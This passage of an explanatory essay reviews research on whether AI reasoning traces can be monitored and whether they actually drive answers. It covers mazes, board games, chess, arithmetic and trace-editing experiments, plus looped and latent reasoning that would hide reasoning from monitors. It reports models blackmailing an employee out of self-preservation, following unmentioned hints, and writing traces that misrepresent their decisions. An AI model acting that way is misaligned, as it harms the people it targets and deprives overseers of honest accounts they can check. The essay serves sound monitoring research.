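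Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose making traces more useful by adding a stage of training that rewards traces for making the model's output easier to predict. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. They tried it on three models whose traces had become harder to monitor, for example because the text had been compressed, and they report improvement in all three. A trace in a private code could also make the output easier to predict, so the reward alone doesn't guarantee plain English. But the result suggests that training doesn't have to make traces worse.

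#### Summaries

Developers can also make traces less useful by releasing only summaries of them. The necessity argument applies to the tokens that the model reads back in while it works. If another process summarizes those tokens for the user, the model's answer doesn't depend on the summary. Even an accurate summary is a report about the record, and an auditor has to trust the developer that it is accurate, much as outsiders had to trust IBM about the Deep Blue logs.

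Korbak and colleagues suggest that publishing full traces might put developers under pressure to train models to produce traces that look safe and avoid embarrassment, which could make the traces less informative. They therefore make no recommendation on whether users should see them. Giving auditors private access might avoid some of that pressure.

#### Reasoning in hidden vectors

The necessity argument also depends on how current transformers work. Researchers have built models that do some of their reasoning in a latent space, passing vectors instead of written words from one stage to the next. One way to do this is to feed the vector from the last layer straight back into the first. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a vector of several thousand numbers can hold far more. Such a model could take as many steps as it needed without writing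 anything. A developer could still save the state that determined its answer, but an auditor would find only lists of numbers.

A looped transformer is a less drastic change. It runs some or all of its layers several times before it writes each token. In the number puzzle, running 60 layers twice would give 120 steps, enough to get from 27 to 1 without writing down intermediate results. The limit would still exist, but fewer problems would exceed it.

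Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used looped transformers in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, and that this alarmed several safety experts. They mainly worried that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read the models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping traces monitorable. Both men had signed the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues.

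### A threshold that moves

Models can also come to need their traces less without any change in design. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, report that models with lower perplexity after their initial training can do more reasoning without writing it down. Some changes of architecture have the same effect. The researchers describe their measures as imperfect proxies, but expect that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces.

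draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draws the same conclusion from a collection of evidence. The post asks all leading developers to publish how their models' perplexity relates to the length of task the models can do without a trace. Lower perplexity is one of the things developers work hardest to achieve, because it generally makes a model better at everything else. A developer who wanted to keep tasks dependent on the trace would therefore be working against ordinary progress.

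Developers' statements became less reassuring during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented the models' limited control over their traces as a reason for confidence in monitoring. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that preserving monitorability remained a core research goal. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's documentation for the later GPT-6.2 Astra reports a further decline on some tests.

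METR's results come from models released in 2025, and its test of whether a clue requires a trace applies only to the model tested. A model from late 2026 might not need a trace for a puzzle that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve only in writing. An auditor who relies on the necessity argument would therefore have to repeat the test on the exact model that made the decision, with tasks like the one it faced.

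## Whether written search works as search

The necessity argument shows that a long calculation has to pass through the text at some point, but not that a trace that looks like a search works as one. In AlphaZero's tree, a discovery several moves deep can change the move the program plays. A written search would work in a similar way if each step followed from earlier ones and what the model found deep in a line could change its choice. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly in games and puzzles with exact rules.

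### A search written out for a maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write out a search before solving a maze. Each maze is a 30-by-30 grid with walls, a start and a goal. The model writes the search, called a trace, and then a plan, which is a route from start to goal. A plan counts as correct if it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, even if a shorter route exists.

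The traces in the training data came from A*, a standard search algorithm. For each square it finds, A* calculates the total of the steps taken from the start and an estimate of the steps remaining. The estimate is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A* keeps an open list of squares it has found but not yet explored. It repeatedly takes the square with the lowest total from this list, moves it to a closed list and adds its neighbours to the open list. When the goal moves to the closed list, A* traces the route back to the start.

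The researchers' version of A* prints a line for each of these operations. Suppose the start is at (1, 1), the goal is at (3, 1), and there are no walls nearby. After closing the start, the trace could continue like this:

| Line of the trace | Meaning |
|---|---|
| create 2 1 c1 c1 | Add square (2, 1), one step from the start and an estimated one from the goal |
| create 1 2 c1 c3 | Add square (1, 2), one step from the start and an estimated three from the goal |
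| close 2 1 c1 c1 | Explore (2, 1), because its total of 2 is lower than 4 |
| create 3 1 c2 c0 | Add the goal, two steps from the start |

Every line has one exact meaning, so a program can check the whole trace. The researchers' validator carries out the operations in order on its own open and closed lists. It rejects a trace if even one line is malformed, enters a wall, jumps to a square that doesn't border the last closed one, or closes a square that isn't on the open list. It also rejects a trace that never closes the goal or that leads to a different route from the plan. None of these checks requires the model to explore the most promising square first, so a valid trace records a legal search, but perhaps not the one A* would have carried out.

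The models had about 380 million parameters, started from random values, and learned only from 500,000 example mazes. One model was trained on mazes without loops, generated by Wilson's algorithm. It gave correct plans for 79.9% of 1,000 new mazes of the same kind, and 97.7% of those plans came with valid traces. From these figures alone, the model seems to have learned A*.

But A* works in any maze, while the model solved none of 1,000 cave-like mazes with open chambers and loops. In a related experiment, it solved only 5 of 100 grids with essentially no maze between start and goal, and it often kept writing until it reached its length limit.

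Valmeekam and colleagues also trained a model on 50,000 mazes for which A* needs between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens, then tested it on easier and harder ones.

| Length of the A* trace in tokens | Correct plans | Valid traces among the correct plans |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000 to 3,500, as in training | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500 to 4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000 to 4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

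Some of this fall in validity is expected, because a longer trace has more operations that can go wrong. Each operation takes five tokens, so a trace in the middle of the training range has about 450 operations. A validity of 87.9% corresponds to roughly one error in every 3,500 operations. At that rate, about 80% of the traces in the two longest groups would still be valid. The actual figures are much lower, so the model probably also got worse at individual operations once the mazes needed longer searches than it had seen in training.

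### Training on the search for a different maze

To test whether the content of the traces mattered, Valmeekam and colleagues trained other models on swapped traces. Each training maze kept its own correct plan but got the A* trace of an unrelated maze. The swapped traces still had the format of ordinary searches but did not describe the maze in the prompt. The researchers did this for the mazes without loops and for a second kind with randomly placed walls.

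| Training mazes | Training traces | Correct plans, same kind of maze | Valid traces among those plans | Correct plans, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | None | 10.0% | – | 0.1% |
| No loops | From the same maze | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| No loops | From another maze | 83.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | From the same maze | 56.2% | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | From another maze | 89.1% | 0% | 95.4% |

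The swapped models did at least as well as the models trained on correct traces, and far better than the model trained on plans alone. They learned to write a search of a different maze and then a correct route through the maze in the prompt. They could hardly have gotten the positions of the walls from that search, so that information must have reached the plan by the shortcut path.

It is less clear why an irrelevant trace helps so much. The additional tokens may let the model compute more in its hidden activations. Predicting millions of well-formed search steps during training may also teach the model something about grids in general. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning. In a smaller experiment, they swapped only some of the traces. Accuracy fell when they swapped a few, then recovered as they swapped more, eventually matching or exceeding that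 of the model trained on correct traces. A model trained on a mixture can't learn a single rule for how the trace relates to the maze.

This experiment shows that a model can get the benefit of writing a search without searching the maze it was given. Models trained on correct traces might still have read their routes from the valid traces they wrote. The experiment can't rule this out, because Valmeekam and colleagues did not alter traces while a model was solving a maze.

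The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, rewarding the models for correct plans. For the model trained on random-wall mazes with correct traces, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct plans with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. As shares of all mazes, these figures work out to a fall from about 46% to 39% for correct plans with valid traces and a rise from about 11% to 50% for those with invalid traces, so the whole gain in accuracy came from correct plans with invalid traces.

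After the same training, the accuracy of the model that had learned on mazes without loops rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and the validity of its traces rose slightly, from 97.1% to 98.2%. Rewarding only answers evidently allows traces to deteriorate but doesn't always cause them to.

These small models learned to imitate one algorithm in a vocabulary of 944 tokens. They had no experience of ordinary language, where words already have meanings that a model can draw on. The researchers also trained Qwen3 8B, a larger model with prior language training, on the same kinds of data and report largely consistent results. The validator is also strict, since it rejects a trace for one wrong line out of hundreds, and such a trace may still contain a useful search. But this strictness can't explain the results for the swapped models, because their traces described the wrong maze from the beginning.

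### Finding the search tree in a trace

Models that reason in ordinary language don't follow a format that a program can execute, so researchers have to reconstruct the search first. Chen and colleagues did this for their four-in-a-row traces from 14 models, mostly open ones from 2025. The board has four rows of nine squares. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square, and the first to get four in a line wins.

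The researchers had GPT-5 read each trace and list every move that the model explicitly considered in it. They told GPT-5 not to add moves that were only implied. The model's own candidate moves form the top level of the tree, the opponent's replies form the next, and so on. To check GPT-5's work, a person read 140 of the traces and drew the trees by hand. GPT-5 produced exactly the same tree for 75% of them, and the typical mismatch was a single move.

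The trees were wide and shallow. The 140 hand-drawn trees had on average about six candidate moves, but only one or two opponent replies and about one move beyond that. Averaged over a tournament, a model's deepest line was 1 to 3.5 moves long, counting both players' moves. Earlier research estimated that human players look four to six moves ahead, but the comparison is loose because that estimate comes from a statistical model of how people play, not from anything they wrote.

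Models that searched more won more often. GPT-OSS-120B built larger trees and won more often at high reasoning effort than at medium. Across the models, those that considered more candidate moves won more often, but looking further ahead made no measurable difference once the number of candidates was taken into account.

### Deleting a branch

If the traces work as searches, removing part of a search should affect the move. Chen and colleagues tested this on three of the models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph of a trace by the candidate move it discussed and how far ahead it looked. The researchers then deleted selected paragraphs, gave the rest back to the model that wrote the trace, and had it answer almost immediately so that it couldn't repeat the missing analysis. They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision, because the model could otherwise have copied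 it. Deleting only those paragraphs changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns.

They then deleted the whole branch about the chosen move, and later restored parts of it. As a control, they did the same to the largest branch about a move the model had not chosen. Each cell gives the share of turns in which the move changed, for the three models in the same order.

| Edit to the trace | Branch of the chosen move | Largest other branch |
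|---|---|---|
| Whole branch deleted | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Text looking only one move ahead restored | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Text about the opponent's replies restored too | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Deleting the chosen branch had a large effect, which is good evidence that these traces influenced the moves. The influence was only partial, since the models still found the same move in 40% to 68% of turns, either from the board or from the rest of the trace. When the text about the candidate move itself was restored, the models nearly always returned to their original choice. Also restoring the text about the opponent's replies made almost no further difference.

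In a search tree, the same deletion has a very different effect. In the ten-simulation example, B won by seven visits to three. One of B's visits evaluated the position directly after B, two evaluated the positions after the replies X and Y, and the other four went deeper. If an auditor deletes B's branch and restores it level by level, counting only the visits that remain, the program's choice changes as follows:

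| What remains of B's branch | Visits to A | Visits to B | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | A |
| The position after B | 3 | 1 | A |
| The opponent's replies as well | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| Everything | 3 | 7 | B |

Restoring only the first level doesn't bring back the original move, because most of B's support came from deeper positions. For the language models, restoring the first level was nearly always enough.

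Deeper positions can also change the average value of a move, which affects where the search goes next. Suppose the network gives the position after B a value of 0 and every position further down that branch a value of 0.5. All the other values stay as they were. With 20 simulations, the first visit to B returns 0, but later visits raise its average, and the search ends with 5 visits to A and 15 to B. If the search evaluates only the position after each candidate move, it gets 0 for B every time and ends with 15 visits to A, 4 to B and 1 to C, so the program plays A.

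### What the text about one move may already contain

The comparison with the tree also shows a weakness in the deletion experiment. If the auditor erases every position below B but leaves B's stored totals alone, the program still plays B, because B's total of seven visits already includes the results of the deeper search. A paragraph in a trace could work like these totals. After several paragraphs of analysis, a model might write that a move looks strong and mention only that move. Chen and colleagues' method would restore this sentence as one-move-ahead analysis, even if the model had looked much further to reach that judgment.

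The deletion experiment therefore shows that the models didn't need access to the deeper text when they answered, but it can't rule out that this text had already influenced their choice of move. To find out, the researchers also tested whether the positions deep in each tree helped to predict the move the model chose.

They needed a way to score positions for this. Their formula, adapted from research on human players, counts features such as two or three pieces in a row with room to become four, and gives credit for pieces near the centre. They fitted the weights separately to 13 of the models, leaving out one with too few usable trees. They then compared four ways of turning the scores into a prediction:

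- The no-tree model scores every legal move by the position it leads to and ignores the trace.
- The myopic model does the same, but only for the candidate moves in the trace.
- The full-tree model scores the positions at the ends of the lines and passes the values back up, assuming that each player picks the reply that is best for them.
- The discount model mixes the myopic and full-tree values, with a setting γ between 0 and 1 for how much the deeper positions count.

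In each model, a candidate's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. Suppose a trace contains a centre move that scores 3, an edge move that scores 1, and an opponent's reply to the centre move that lowers its score to −4. The myopic model gives the centre move a probability of 88%. The full-tree model values the centre move at −4, so it gives the edge move more than 99%. The discount model values the centre move at 3 − 7γ, so that move remains the favourite until γ reaches about 0.29.

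The myopic model predicted the choices better than the full-tree model for every language model. When the two made different predictions and one of them was right, the myopic model was right in 1,236 turns and the full-tree model in 512. The best value of γ was close to zero throughout. Both models did better than the no-tree model, so knowing which moves were considered in a trace helped predict the choices. The myopic model's advantage over the full-tree model fits the results of the deletion experiment, and it makes it less likely that a short verdict in the restored text contained the findings of a deeper search.

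The scoring formula used for prediction might describe early positions better than later ones, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a more general set of features. The myopic model still fit better for all 13 models, but γ rose to between 0.21 and 0.44 for three of them, so deeper positions may have had some influence in those models. The traces also list so few replies that the full-tree model often has to assume the opponent will play the only one mentioned. A sensible player might give such a thin analysis little weight, and Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring it could be reasonable if the models often misjudge future positions.

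The results come from one unfamiliar game, and the analysis excluded the closed models in the tournament. Even so, these traces could easily mislead a reader, because a line of play three moves deep looks like the reason for a move when a simpler judgement of the next position predicts the choice better.

### Training on moves or on lines of play

Training might make a model's choices depend more on the lines it writes. Dionisopoulos and colleagues compared two kinds of chess data as preparation for reinforcement learning. They used Qwen2.5 7B, an open language model that was initially poor at chess. In the Best Move data, the model is given a board and immediately gives the strongest move. In the Best Line data, it gives the next four to six moves of best play by both sides and a number for how much the position changes in value. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote a trace before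 each answer and was rewarded for correct answers to several kinds of chess question.

The two approaches produced players of similar strength. In the larger runs, the Best Move model picked the best of five moves 60% of the time and the Best Line model 57%. But the Best Move model increasingly wrote traces that had little to do with its answer. In one example, it wrote about moving the king to f2 and making the rooks more active, then moved a pawn from b2 to b3. According to the researchers, the models trained on lines of play mostly played moves consistent with their reasoning.

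Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the Best Move model had learned to choose good moves within its layers but reasoned poorly in words. Its written reasoning might have been a justification for a move it had already chosen.

The evidence for consistency comes from another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, which scored how well each trace matched its final move. Its scores correlated only moderately with those of two of the researchers (0.68 and 0.43). The scores also measured only whether the trace agreed with the move, not whether it caused the move, so a post-hoc rationalization would score well. A low score is more informative, because a trace that recommends one move before the model plays another can't be a full account of the choice.

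The advantage of training on lines may also depend on how much the model is trained and what else is in the data. The judge's average score for consistency, effectiveness and efficiency fell from 5.0 to 2.2 out of 10 during the larger Best Move run, but went from 4.9 to 5.1 during the larger Best Line run. In smaller runs that each used only one type of data, the average fell for both, from 4.6 to 2.1 for Best Move and from 4.2 to 2.4 for Best Line.

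The researchers also tried teaching the model to search in words. A program ran an alpha-beta search with Stockfish's help and described it in sentences, giving candidate moves, the opponent's replies, position values and reasons for dropping a line. Unlike traces from a language model, this text contained no illegal moves or invented pieces. Yet a model trained mainly on it did worse after reinforcement learning than one trained on ordinary traces from a larger language model. It gave a legal move 67% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on ordinary traces and 93% for the model trained on Best Move data.

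The wording of the searches seems to have been much easier to learn than the chess. When the researchers trained a small model on the same text, it learned to predict 71% of the tokens with almost complete certainty. These were largely the stock phrases the program used to describe a search, while the moves and values remained hard to predict. Small amounts of the written searches did no obvious harm in a varied mixture, and the mixtures gave the best results overall.

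### Guessing the move from its explanation

If a written analysis explains a move, a reader might be able to work out which move it supports even with the move's name removed. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) tested this with 200 endgame puzzles from Lichess. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini chose a move for each position and explained it. Parfenova then masked the names of moves in the explanation and had a language model guess the chosen move from the board and the remaining text.

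When GPT-4.1-mini did the guessing itself, it recovered its own move 38% to 40% of the time and the correct solution to the puzzle only 6% to 9% of the time, so the explanations pointed more to the move it had played than to the right one. But GPT-4.1-mini might have recovered its own moves because it would choose the same move again from the same board. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, which don't have this advantage, recovered GPT-4.1-mini's moves at most 10% of the time.

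Parfenova then ran more controls with the other two models on 50 of the puzzles.

| What the guessing model saw | Llama recovered the move | Qwen recovered the move |
|---|---|---|
| The board alone | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| The board and the masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| The board and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| The board and the unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

Adding the masked explanations to the board improved the models' guesses very little. Some of the gap between masked and unmasked text arose because the models often failed to give a readable move unless the explanation named one, and Parfenova counted these failures as wrong guesses.

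Masking the moves also removes most of the search. If someone deleted every move from AlphaZero's principal variation, nothing would be left, although the search had determined which move it played. A low recovery rate therefore shows only that the remaining language, about active rooks or advancing pawns, was too general to single out a move. The analysis may still have played a part in the choice. A high rate wouldn't have shown that the explanation caused the choice. Parfenova describes the test as a measure of what an explanation communicates, not of how the model reached its decision.

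Familiar chess vocabulary could be misleading. In pawn endings, the model's move could be guessed from its explanation 55% of the time when the explanation mentioned an idea typical of such endings, compared with 26% when it didn't. But the moves with such explanations were correct only slightly more often, at 14% compared with 11%. In rook endings, moves with such explanations were also easier to guess, but they were correct slightly less often.

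Text about a different chess puzzle still influenced how a model ranked moves. Parfenova measured how highly another Qwen model ranked each legal move after reading different texts. Compared with showing the board alone, adding a short explanation from a different puzzle reduced how often the correct move was in the model's top three from 42% to 26%, and adding a longer calculation from a different puzzle reduced it from 40% to 22%. This is the opposite of the result with the swapped mazes, where models had learned in training to expect a search that didn't match.

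### Correct answers with invalid working

School arithmetic shows more clearly when the content of a trace matters, because each step has to use particular earlier results. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems. Two of the researchers also worked on the maze study, so the studies are not fully independent.

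One problem is to count the organs in a salt marsh. Each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine), and the number of manatees is three more than that, or 21. Each manatee also has as many salivary glands as there are manatees, so 21. To keep the numbers small, every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. Each manatee therefore has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which becomes 16, and the marsh has 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14. The problem also mentions walruses, which don't affect the answer.

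The program that generates the problems also sets which quantities each step should use, so it can check each step of a trace. Suppose a model adds the 18 ilea to the 21 manatees instead of the 21 salivary glands. The sum is still 39, but the step is wrong because the model has counted animals as organs. A reader who checked only the arithmetic would miss the mistake.

The researchers trained their main model only on correct traces for problems of up to 15 operations, then tested it on longer ones.

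| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, just over half of the invalid traces that ended in correct answers had no grammar or arithmetic mistakes. They failed only when the program compared them with the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity. An auditor might find such a trace convincing. The model had never seen an invalid trace in training and had no incentive to hide anything, so unfamiliar length was enough to produce these traces.

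Earlier researchers had noticed that models trained on these problems calculate only the quantities they need, and took this as a sign of planning. Puduppully and colleagues point out that the training traces included only those quantities. When they trained a model on traces that included every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its own traces for 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary quantities, compared with 99.9% for the original model.

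They also changed the question at the end of each problem so that the original model could stop before the usual final quantity. Among its correct answers to 20-operation problems, the share of traces with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. Nearly all the extra steps led towards the answer to the original question, which is evidence that the model had partly learned to work towards a fixed endpoint. But more than 96% of the traces still contained only what the new question required, so the researchers' claim that the ability fails under this test is too strong.

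Swapping traces between problems had a different effect here than in the mazes. Over the whole training range, the model trained on swapped traces got 81.7% right, compared with 87.6% for a model that wrote no trace. Its accuracy fell steeply as the number of operations grew. It correctly answered nearly every problem of up to four operations, about 30% of those with 11, and 20% of those with 15. Always answering zero would score about 15%. The model trained on correct traces got 98.8% of the 15-operation problems right, so accuracy on these problems depended mostly on the content of the trace.

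This pattern fits the necessity argument, under which the content of the trace should matter only on the longer problems. The mazes may have been different because more of the search for a route can happen in parallel, though neither study tested this.

The intermediate results can be useful even when they don't form a valid trace. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces in which they had shuffled the words and numbers of the opening sentences and left the later sentences intact. When about 29% of the tokens were out of order, none of the model's traces passed the checks, but it still answered 75% of the 15-operation problems correctly, three times as many as the model that wrote no trace.

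## Whether the written trace determines the answer

The maze and arithmetic models had learned from traces that a program generated, so a program could also check the traces they wrote. An auditor will more often have a trace that a general-purpose model wrote in its own words, with no definition of what each step should contain. Researchers can still test whether such a trace affects the answer by cutting it short, altering a step, having the model write a different continuation, or reading the model's activations while it writes.

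### Cutting traces short and planting mistakes

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) applied several of these tests to a chat model with 175 billion parameters. The researchers, nearly all at Anthropic, gave the model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and drew 100 traces for each question, averaging four sentences per trace. They cut each trace off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and each time asked the model to answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after four, the last three probably didn't change it.

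They also planted a mistake in one sentence and let the model write the rest. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had multiplied the two figures and chosen the right option, 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

For four of the eight sets, the table gives roughly how often each edit changed the answer, averaged over the places where the researchers made it.

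| Questions | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions from a civil service exam | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

The traces for the logic questions affected many answers but barely improved accuracy, so a trace can influence an answer without making it better. Replacing the trace with rows of dots didn't raise accuracy on any of the sets, so extra tokens alone didn't help the model. Rewording the trace made little difference, which is evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording.

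Smaller models often depended on their traces more than larger ones did on the same task, and models depended on them less for easier sums. The researchers suggest that a model relies on its trace when it can't do the task without one. Their percentages come from an old model that wrote four sentences, so they can't be applied to current reasoning models, which write hundreds. However, later research has also found that dependence on the trace differs between tasks.

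### Which steps do the work

These tests treat a trace as a whole, but some steps may affect the answer while others may not. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured each step's effect on the answer separately. They call a step "true thinking" if it affects the answer and "decorative" if it has almost no effect.

Altering one step at a time can give the wrong result, as Zhao and colleagues explain in a post about an earlier version of the work. Suppose a model solves an equation and then checks the solution by a different method. Altering a number in the check may leave the answer unchanged, because the solution is still there above it. The check could nevertheless have rescued the answer if the solution had contained a mistake. The researchers therefore alter each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with small errors in all of them. Each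 time, they ask for an answer immediately after the step and record the probability of the model's original answer. For the check, the results might be:

| Earlier steps | Check intact | Check altered |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 95% | 94% |
| Altered | 70% | 10% |

The check makes a difference of 1 percentage point in the top row and 60 in the bottom row. Its score is 0.305, the average of these two differences expressed as a fraction. A test that used only the top row would have classed the check as decorative.

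The researchers counted a step as decorative if its score was 0.005 or less. On competition mathematics, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. All three are recent open models. Decorative steps and working steps alternated within the same trace. In the earlier version, 12% of one model's self-checks (passages like "wait, let's check again") and 21% of another's were decorative.

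These shares may be too high, because the method has the model answer immediately after each step. A good plan near the start of a trace might score low because it doesn't help the model answer right away, even though it could shape everything the model writes next. This may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average.

Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super's traces preserved most of its accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The shortened traces still contained results that the model might have needed the missing steps to reach. Further training gives better evidence that some steps were unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened traces, and its reasoning on new problems fell from 732 tokens to 488 with accuracy unchanged at 88%. (They describe this as a 66% reduction, but it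 is a reduction of one third.)

They also found a direction in the models' activations that influences whether a model uses a step. Adding it to the activations for a step could make a model follow an error it had ignored, and subtracting it could make the model ignore one it had followed. The words were the same in both cases, so a reader of the trace would have seen no difference.

### Edits that the model would not have written

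All of these experiments insert text that the model didn't write into its trace. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this affects the results. They used one scenario in which an AI agent can protect itself by threatening to expose an employee's affair, and another in which it can expose private information as a whistleblower. They inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as ones expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern, into the traces of open reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1.

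Some of the sentences were off-policy, meaning that the model would probably not have written them at that point. The researchers wrote these by hand or took them from other models' traces or the same model's traces in other contexts. To get on-policy sentences, they had the model write many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning. The off-policy sentences barely changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing, while the on-policy sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the behaviour.

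The handwritten sentences often changed the text right around them. In the blackmail scenario, the plan in the nearby text changed after 64.7% of handwritten insertions and 67.4% of on-policy ones. Much of the difference in the final outcome therefore probably arose later, when the model returned to its original plan. Macar and colleagues explain in slides for the 2026 ICLR conference that unfamiliar text triggers error correction, and the model then ignores or overwrites the edit.

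A small effect is ambiguous in any study that deletes or rewrites part of a trace, including the deletion of branches in four-in-a-row. The original text might not have mattered, or the model might have recovered from an edit that didn't fit. Nostalgebraist made a similar objection about words put into a speaker's mouth. A large effect is easier to interpret, since the model's answer changed despite any tendency to recover. On-policy edits, which the model writes itself, have a different weakness. A sentence of doubt may also introduce a new plan, which could account for some of the effect that the researchers attribute to the doubt.

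A model can also write a deleted idea again a few sentences later, so Macar and colleagues resampled the text until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace, and counted the attempts. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts. Removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail, even though a reader would naturally take them as the motive. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more influence.

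#### Influence spread over many sentences

Resampling can also show how an unmentioned hint affects the answer. Macar and colleagues collected 40 traces in which a smaller version of R1 followed a professor's hint without mentioning it. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, along with the first sentence of the trace, then the first two, and so on. From each point, the model finished the reasoning 100 times. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as more sentences were included, and no single sentence caused the rise. The word "Wait" also appeared 30% less often in traces written with the hint, so the model seems to have reconsidered less. An auditor looking for one false step in such a trace might not find any.

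The same paper studied a decision much like the loan case. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job. The researchers changed only the name on each résumé, to suggest a different ethnicity and gender. Traces almost never mention such characteristics as reasons. For each version, the researchers generated 500 traces, resampled the rest of the reasoning from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences to estimate their effect on the decision. Sentences describing a candidate as overqualified, for example, made rejection more likely. By comparing how often each argument appeared under different names, the researchers could work out how a name influenced the decision through arguments that never referred to it.

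An auditor of loan decisions could do the same with postcodes, but would need hundreds of traces. If the model discusses debts more often for applicants from one postcode, and discussing them makes rejection more likely, the auditor has found a way the postcode affects the answer.

### When the answer stops changing

A commitment point is the place in a trace after which the model's answer no longer changes. Researchers look for it by cutting the trace short and making the model answer, or by using a probe to read the likely answer from the model's activations. Three studies from 2026 found that models often reach this point well before they finish writing the trace.

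#### Before the trace states the answer

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares when an answer appears in a model's activations with when it appears in the text. The researchers tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of reasoning problems. After each step, they measured the probability of the correct answer using the logit lens, a method that converts activations from a given layer into word probabilities. They treated the model as committed to the answer once this probability passed 30%, and the text as having reached the answer once it appeared there.

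The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, with a range of 4% to 92% depending on the model and the problems. The researchers detected 168,302 mismatches, in overlapping categories, and in 58.0% of them the model's probability hardly changed while the text continued. Replacing the text of such steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more.

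A trace can contain mismatches without being misleading. If a model is 40% confident of an answer and works through three more lines before stating it, all three lines count as mismatches. The conclusion of a good proof also comes at the end. The 61.9% figure is therefore better evidence about timing than about whether the text describes the model's reasoning.

#### After the commitment boundary

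In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced the model to answer after every sentence of its trace and looked for the sentence that raised its confidence most, which they call the commitment boundary. In gpt-oss-20b, one of their three models, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so the answer usually emerged quite suddenly. Gemma 4 often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

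The researchers then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for hard competition problems. They either changed numbers in the text up to the boundary and removed everything after it, or changed numbers after the boundary and left everything before it intact.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer unchanged, edits before the boundary | Answer unchanged, edits after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
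| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text up to the boundary clearly mattered more. But the comparison made this result more likely, because removing the rest of the trace also removed any later check that could have corrected the altered numbers. The text after the boundary also had some influence. Changing half its numbers changed 28% of the answers, even though the original solution was still above it. Scalena and colleagues therefore go too far when they call this later text epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the decision without affecting it.

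Before the boundary, the model sometimes settled on other answers with high confidence and then dropped them. Traces with these intermediate guesses were more than twice as long as those that went directly to the final answer. Separate traces for the same problem also tended to pass through the same guesses, so these changes of answer were more than random variation in the wording.

#### Easy questions and hard ones

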